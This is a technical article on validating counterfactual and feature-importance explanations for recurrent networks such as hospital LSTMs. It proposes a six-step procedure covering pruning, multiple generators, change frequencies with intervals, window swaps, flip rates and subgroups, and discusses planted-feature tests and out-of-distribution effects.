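*Relaxed Parameter Sharing* (2019) covers only half of the comparison, because it did not search for edits that flip predictions. It applied input gradients and permutation importance to an LSTM variant that predicts complications and death in hospital patients. It used permutation partly because gradients are poorly suited to discrete features, and it warns that gradients capture a feature's local effect and ignore global trends. When it permuted features at different times in the stay, respiratory rate was at first the most important for predicting death, and temperature became more important later.

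*Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (2018) searched for such edits in a deep model of medical records and combined them across patients, but did not include a permutation ranking for comparison. The edits changed recent events more often than distant ones. Sood and Craven similarly found recent windows important when they used permutation on their intensive-care LSTM. However, the models differ, and a gradient-based search could favour recent events simply because gradients shrink as they pass back to earlier ones.

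Zheng and colleagues tested both importance scores and counterfactuals on LSTMs, but they judged each by its own criteria and did not compare how the two rank features. In their tests, M-CELS, a competing counterfactual method, did worse on LSTMs than on convolutional networks, so its results on convolutional networks may overstate how well it works on recurrent ones.

Global and local scores can also agree closely on a recurrent network. Hriez (2026), in *A multi-method explainable AI for analyzing hybrid SARIMAX-GRU temperature forecasting*, explained a GRU that corrects a statistical model's forecasts of server temperatures. Scores from permutation importance, SHAP and Integrated Gradients correlated at 0.93 to 1.00, while agreement with LIME varied. The inputs were past forecasting errors, and the GRU relied mainly on the latest four. The agreement is less informative because a few inputs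 dominated, as the loan grade did in LendingClub. Hriez did not include counterfactuals.

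## How can a local finding be checked against the whole dataset?

A researcher can check a local finding by testing the same channel, window or edit on many other sequences and comparing the results with the effect of arbitrary changes of the same size. Suppose an LSTM flags a hospital patient as high-risk, and a counterfactual removes the alarm by changing the patient's oxygen supply over the last eight hours. The same change may work for most patients, for a small group or for this patient alone. The six steps below help distinguish these cases. Researchers have tested most of the steps separately, largely on other kinds of model, but no published study appears to have run all of them on one recurrent network.

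Before starting, it helps to split the patients into two groups, one for finding edits and one for testing them, because a channel that stood out in certain records will usually look more important in those records than in new ones.

### Step 1: prune the edit

Every later count treats a needless change like a needed one, so the needless ones have to go first. Some searches have little reason to avoid them. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (2020), which introduced CoMTE, describes a search that minimises

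max(0, 0.95 − p)² + λ·max(0, c − 3)

where p is the predicted probability of the target class and c is the number of replaced channels. Suppose replacing one channel raises p to 0.6, which already flips a two-class prediction. This edit has a loss of 0.12. Replacing three channels to reach 0.95 has a loss of zero, so this objective favours the longer edit.

Undoing the changes one at a time removes the unnecessary ones, but the order can affect which channels remain, so the researcher should repeat the pruning in several random orders and keep every distinct result.

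### Step 2: use more than one generator

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists the explanations that ten counterfactual algorithms gave for one rejected loan applicant in a tabular dataset, and the explanations vary widely. If only one generator's explanation involves oxygen, the reason may be that generator's distance measure or choice of donors. For time series, Schlegel and Seidl's open-source library, CFTS, implements many of the generators in their survey.

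Two generators are most useful together when they search in different ways, such as by gradient search and by substitution. Each generator should have its own ranking, because pooling the edits would give more weight to whichever generator returned more of them. Computing time limits how many sequences and generators can be used. Swamy and colleagues needed half an hour per student for their bidirectional LSTMs, and at that rate, explaining 200 sequences would take 100 hours per method.

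### Step 3: count changes, with intervals over instances

FLEX, a method by Keshtmand and colleagues, counts feature changes at three levels. The local score is a feature's change frequency for one instance. The global score averages this frequency over a random sample of the instances with the undesirable prediction, and the regional score averages it over one chosen instance and its nearest neighbours. FLEX measures nearness by Hamming distance, the number of features on which two instances differ. A change in a continuous feature counts only if it exceeds a chosen fraction of the feature's range.

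The main test used 12,316 records of traffic accidents in Addis Ababa. A random forest predicted each accident's severity with 83% accuracy on the test set. Keshtmand and colleagues drew 200 accidents and used DiCE to generate ten counterfactuals for each, aiming to change the model's prediction from "severe" to "minor". They did not let DiCE change fixed attributes such as the driver's age and sex.

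| Feature | Change frequency (mean ± standard deviation) | Rank by change frequency | Rank by SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving experience | 0.34 ± 0.24 | 1 | 3 |
| Cause of accident | 0.33 ± 0.23 | 2 | 2 |
| Type of junction | 0.29 ± 0.24 | 3 | 1 |
| Type of collision | 0.28 ± 0.22 | 4 | 6 |
| Vehicle movement | 0.23 ± 0.22 | 5 | 4 |
| Weather | 0.22 ± 0.22 | 6 | 7 |
| Pedestrian movement | 0.22 ± 0.17 | 7 | 9 |
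| Light | 0.20 ± 0.21 | 8 | 5 |
| Road surface | 0.10 ± 0.13 | 9 | 8 |

The squared differences between the two ranks add up to 28, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 6·28/(9·80), or about 0.77. On a second dataset, of loan applications, the correlation is about 0.75. There the credit score changed in 76% of counterfactuals and also ranked first under SHAP by a wide margin.

The standard deviations are large because the accidents differ widely, and for light and road surface they exceed the mean. The standard error of the average is much smaller. For driving experience it is 0.24/√200, or 0.017, so a 95% interval runs from about 31% to 37%. Cause of accident, at 33%, lies inside that interval, so the order of the top two is unsettled, but road surface is clearly last. The calculation uses 200 instances rather than 2,000 counterfactuals because the ten edits of one accident share a starting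 point. To estimate how stable the ranking is, one can draw 200 instances with replacement many times, recompute the ranking each time and report how often each feature stays in the top three.

The regional results are much less certain, because each region contained only five accidents. With the same spread, a regional frequency of 34% would have an interval of about 30 points in either direction. Narrowing that to five points would take about 90 accidents. Keshtmand and colleagues report correlations between regional and global frequencies of 0.35 for drivers with more than ten years' experience and 0.50 for those with less than one. They conclude that explanations depend on the region. But if the errors in different features are independent, noise alone would lower the correlation to roughly 0.6 even for five accidents drawn at random from the whole dataset. A fair test would compare each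 region with many random groups of the same size.

The paper also gives two different features as the one that mattered most to the experienced drivers, type of junction in one place and vehicle movement in another. All five accidents were collisions between vehicles at a crossing. The counterfactuals changed the junction in 44% of cases and the type of collision in 50%.

### What must change for sequences

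FLEX's regions rely on Hamming distance, which would not work on hospital records. Two patients' heart rates differ at nearly every hour, so almost any two records with 240 continuous readings are the maximum Hamming distance apart. A distance for sequences, such as dynamic time warping, can replace it. One can also compare the network's final hidden states, which groups patients whom the model treats alike, even if their readings look different.

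For sequences, the method has to count changed channels or windows instead of columns. FLEX's threshold then becomes essential, because some generators alter every entry slightly. One possible rule counts a channel as changed if its average change exceeds a tenth of its range. If records have different lengths, hours should be counted backwards from the prediction or from some event, so that the same window means the same thing for every patient.

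A long hospital stay often yields several overlapping sequences. Drawing sequences independently would make the intervals too narrow, so the resampling has to draw patients and include all of each patient's sequences.

### Step 4: swap the named window beside comparable ones

If the pruned edits keep changing the last eight hours of oxygen, the next step is to swap that window between patients in the test group. The researcher should record how many predictions change as well as how much the error rises, since a channel can change many predictions without affecting the average error.

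The rise has to be compared with the rises from other swaps, because swapping almost any late window will affect an LSTM that relies mainly on recent hours. Swapping other channels over the same eight hours shows whether oxygen matters more than other late readings, and swapping oxygen over earlier eight-hour windows shows whether the late hours matter more than earlier ones. If the named window were no different from m random controls, it would produce the largest rise with probability 1/(m + 1). With five channels there are only four controls at the same hours, so the chance is one in five. With the 76 channels of Sood and Craven's LSTM, it would be about 1.3%.

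Swapping windows of equal length can still change the input by different amounts. For example, swapping a nearly constant channel hardly changes it. The controls should therefore also match the named window in the average size of the change, measured in standard deviations.

Trying more than one type of replacement is worthwhile. In *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification*, Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024) compared ten rankings of time steps, including a random one and the correct one, on synthetic series of 50 steps with a planted important region. They replaced the values at the top-ranked steps and measured how much accuracy fell. They used four types of replacement: a mean or random noise around it, each calculated for that step alone or for the whole dataset. On the hardest dataset, the correct ranking came sixth with a single type of replacement but first when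 they combined all four. Across ten datasets, the combined test put the correct ranking first nine times and the random one last every time. None of the five classifiers was recurrent.

### Step 5: apply the same edit to other sequences

Swapping tests the channel, but not the change the counterfactual made to it. To test that change, the researcher applies it to other sequences with the same prediction and records the flip rate, which is the share of those sequences whose prediction changes.

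The small recurrent network from the first section shows why the flip rate needs a baseline. Of its 64 possible inputs, 36 belong to class 1. Switching off a_3 flips 24 of these, or 67%, whereas switching off one of the other entries flips 13% on average. Switching off b_2 and b_3 together flips only 33%, whereas switching off one of the other 14 pairs flips 47% on average. Both edits are irreducible for the input where we found them, but only the edit of a_3 generalises better than the average edit of the same size.

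To apply an edited measurement to other sequences, the researcher can copy either the new value, such as an oxygen flow of two litres a minute, or the change, such as a reduction of four litres a minute. Copying the value leaves a sequence unchanged if the patient is already at two litres, and copying the change can produce a negative flow. The researcher should report which method they used and how many sequences it altered.

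In *UniCoMTE*, Li, Sencan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an edit that corrects one prediction also corrects others, using a convolutional network that reads 12-lead electrocardiograms. Their version of CoMTE replaces stretches of individual leads with stretches from a training recording, and it needed 2.93 replacements on average to flip a prediction. They took normal recordings that the network had mislabelled with one of six heart conditions, found an edit that corrected the label on one, and applied it to others with the same error. The edits corrected 43% to 58% of these other recordings, depending on the condition.

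These rates suggest that the network's errors have something in common, but Li and colleagues give no rate for randomly chosen stretches for comparison. The lowest rate, for atrial fibrillation, comes from only eight recordings. Mislabelled recordings may lie closer to the decision boundary than correctly labelled ones, which would make them easier to flip. An edit can also transfer because it damages the signal. Medical experts who reviewed some of the counterfactuals found one with flat or distorted stretches that carried no clinical information.

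If one edit does not transfer well, a small set of edits may. *GALACTIC* (2026), a method for explaining clusters of time series, scores a set of edits by the share of series that at least one edit moves to another cluster. According to the paper, moving more series typically takes larger edits or more of them.

A related measure comes from work on graphs, such as molecules. Huang, Kosan and colleagues (2023), in *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, look for a small set C of counterfactual graphs that lie close to as many inputs as possible. With G for the set of inputs and θ for the largest distance allowed, they define

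coverage(C) = (number of inputs in G within distance θ of some graph in C) / (number of inputs in G)

This check measures coverage, which is how many inputs have one of the chosen counterfactuals nearby, and does not reapply an edit. The table gives the coverage of ten graphs on four datasets.

| Source of the ten graphs | NCI1 | Mutagenicity | AIDS | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real graphs of the desired class | 16.5% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 8.5% |
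| Local counterfactuals (RCExplainer) | 15.2% | 32.0% | 9.0% | 8.7% |
| Local counterfactuals (CFF) | 17.6% | 30.4% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Search for global coverage | 27.9% | 37.1% | 14.7% | 10.9% |

On most of the datasets, counterfactuals made for single graphs covered little more of the input than real graphs did. The global search covered more, perhaps partly because the local methods could only remove edges, but it still left more than 60% of the inputs uncovered on every dataset. Coverage could also be measured for sequences, given a suitable distance between them.

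### Carrying a finding to sentences of other lengths

An edit to one text is hard to transfer to another because words in the same position, such as the fourth word of two reviews, are unrelated. *ReX* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) addresses this for local explanations by adding conditions on word order and position. In one of its examples, an LSTM sentiment classifier labels a sentence about someone who never fails an exam as positive, and one about someone who never attends lectures and so fails as negative. The standard Anchor method, which looks for words that are enough to keep a prediction, returns "never" and "fails" as the explanation for both.

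ReX adds the distance between the two words. The rule for the positive sentence becomes

there are positions i and j with word i = "never", word j = "fails" and j − i = 1

In the rule for the negative sentence, "fails" comes at least two positions after "never". ReX can also restrict the position of a single word. It learns such rules without changing the explanation method, by removing words from the sentence and swapping pairs of words so that the explanation draws on sentences with different lengths and word orders.

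For the LSTM, this raised the average coverage of a rule from 1.9% to 10.8%, and the share of covered inputs that kept the original prediction rose slightly, from 84.7% to 86.5%. In a test with 19 students, the share of correct guesses about the LSTM's output on new sentences rose from 48% to 87%, excluding cases where students said they didn't know.

Coverage here means the share of artificially altered versions of one sentence that match the rule. It does not measure how many sentences in the dataset match. To check a rule globally, the researcher would have to find every matching sentence in the test set and count how many get the predicted label. An edit can also be written as a rule, such as "delete 'never' wherever it comes directly before 'fails'". For measurements, the rule could require a fall in blood pressure followed by a change in oxygen within four hours. Liu and Zhang also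 tried ReX on a recurrent network that detects anomalies in heart recordings. Coverage rose from 4.6% to 8.7%, but they explained only nine inputs. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to alter some time series realistically.

### Step 6: repeat by class and subgroup

An average can hide an effect that exists in only one class. Suppose replacing oxygen readings with zero removes 60% of the alarms but never creates one. If the model raises an alarm for 10% of patients, only 6% of all predictions change. Reporting removed and created alarms separately would reveal the effect.

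Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found that perturbation effects differed between classes in two convolutional networks on four single-channel datasets. They replaced the values at the time steps that an explanation ranked highest, then separately at those it ranked lowest, and measured the gap between the two effects on the predicted probability. The replacement values that worked best on average often had the largest differences between classes. Baer and colleagues suggest that a network may associate a replacement value such as zero with one class, so inserting that value strengthens the prediction of that class instead of weakening it.

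Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the average. For two classes with average scores D_0 and D_1, the adjusted score is

(average over all instances) − α·|D_1 − D_0|/2

If the two classes are the same size and one scores 1 and the other 0, the average is 0.5, and the adjusted score with α = 1 is zero. Reporting both class scores is more informative for an audit, because the penalty does not show which class has the problem.

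Subgroups such as age bands or hospital wards should be handled the same way, with enough patients in each for a useful interval. Testing dozens of subgroups will produce some striking results by chance, so they also need the false discovery correction that TIME uses for channels.

### Reading the local and global results together

These steps give the researcher a local score, such as the change frequency after pruning, and a global score, the effect of swapping. In the table, "high" means clearly above the comparable controls.

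| Local score | Global score | What it suggests | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model depends on the channel in individual cases and across the dataset | Data from another hospital or period |
| High | Low | The channel hardly varies in the data, has a close copy, or matters only to a small group; or the edits are unrealistic | Swap correlated channels together, and repeat within subgroups |
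| Low | High | The generator avoids the channel because other edits are cheaper; or the swaps create impossible records | Let the generator change only this channel, and draw replacement values that fit the rest of the record |
| Low | Low | These tests give no sign of dependence, though the channel may act only together with others | Change groups of channels at once |

The flip rate helps interpret the second row. If the oxygen edit also flips the predictions for most other high-risk patients, a low permutation score probably reflects the limited variation in the data. If it flips hardly any, the finding may apply only to the original patient and a few similar ones.

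### Try the procedure on a model with a planted answer

A researcher can test the procedure itself by training a network on data whose labels depend on a known feature. For the hospital LSTM, they could add a short rise in heart rate to half the records and make the label depend on that rise. The new model must predict well on these records before the test begins, because the procedure can't find a feature the network never learned.

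*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) did this for text classifiers by planting words that determine the label, then checking whether methods that score each word ranked the planted words at the top. The table shows the precision of three rankings for an LSTM trained on film reviews, where 1 is perfect.

| What determines the label | Gradient times input | Size of the gradient | Random ranking |
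|---|---|---|---|
| One planted word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| A planted word, if another word is also present | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| The order of two planted words | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

Both methods are perfect for a single word but much worse for combinations. In the second row, an analyst would have to read to about position 212 in the gradient-times-input ranking to find all the planted words, compared with 161 in a random ranking. The results also depend on the type of model. On shorter review sentences, the size of the gradient had a precision of at least 0.99 for all three rules with BERT, a transformer, but only about 0.5 for the two combined rules with the LSTM.

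A procedure that works on a transformer or on a single planted feature may therefore fail on an LSTM that combines features. The planted features should resemble the suspected ones. For example, planting two copies of a channel, or a flag that appears in only 1% of records, would show whether the steps above can detect those cases.

An explanation can differ from the planted answer and still be correct. Baer et al. (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, distinguish between finding the planted region and finding what the model relies on. If the planted region is ten hours of high heart rate, a network may rely on only three of them, and a correct explanation would leave out the other seven.

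### Train on the kinds of input the test will create

Blanking or swapping can produce inputs unlike any in the training data, and the model's response to them may not reflect what it learned. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give an example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose a network learns the sentiment of single words, and an explanation replaces the word with a placeholder. The importance of every word then depends on the network's output for the placeholder. If the placeholder never appeared in training, that output comes largely from the random starting weights and the training settings.

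They propose to include such inputs in training. Each text appears twice in its batch, once complete and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random, with the same label both times. On six datasets, this lowered the accuracy of BERT models by only 0.7 points on average. When they removed random words, the retrained models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than the standard ones.

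Retraining also changed how important words appeared to be. On one question-answering dataset, removing the words that a random search selected lowered the standard model's confidence by 56 points and the retrained model's by 32. Unfamiliar inputs may have inflated the first figure, although the two models may also rely on different words. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the method removes all influence of the starting weights.

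The same experiments support the use of random controls. With the same computing budget, LIME did worse than a random search in nine of ten comparisons of how well the selected words alone preserved the prediction.

Hase and colleagues tested only transformers. An LSTM has no attention mask to hide missing entries, but the researcher could add a channel that marks them and train on records with random windows missing. The training should include the same replacements as the later test, because a network that has learned to handle missing values may not handle swapped ones. Training for robustness can also reduce accuracy more in other models. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) reports that adding noise during training lowered the accuracy of classifiers that were not deep networks.

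Retraining produces a new model, so the results may not apply to one already in use. If the existing model can't be changed, training several copies with different random starts and repeating the swaps on each provides a partial check. An effect that varies widely between equally accurate copies may depend on chance features of training. If it does, a finding about the deployed model can still be true, but it is weak evidence of what the model learned from the data.

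### What passing every check would leave open

Even if oxygen passes every check, the model may be using something other than the patient's need for oxygen. Staff may measure it more often when they are worried, and swapping the channel changes both the values and the pattern of measured and missing hours. To separate their effects, the researcher would have to swap the values while keeping the pattern fixed.

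The checks also would not show that changing a patient's oxygen supply changes the patient's risk. In the accident study, 42% of the counterfactuals for the experienced drivers changed the driver's experience. Read causally, that would mean less experience makes an accident less severe. Keshtmand and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a possible reason, but the random forest may have learned a non-causal pattern in the records.

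The list of channels that pass may also be incomplete. For example, a network could use blood pressure only when oxygen readings are missing. If every patient in the test group has complete oxygen readings, neither editing nor swapping blood pressure alone would reveal this dependence.
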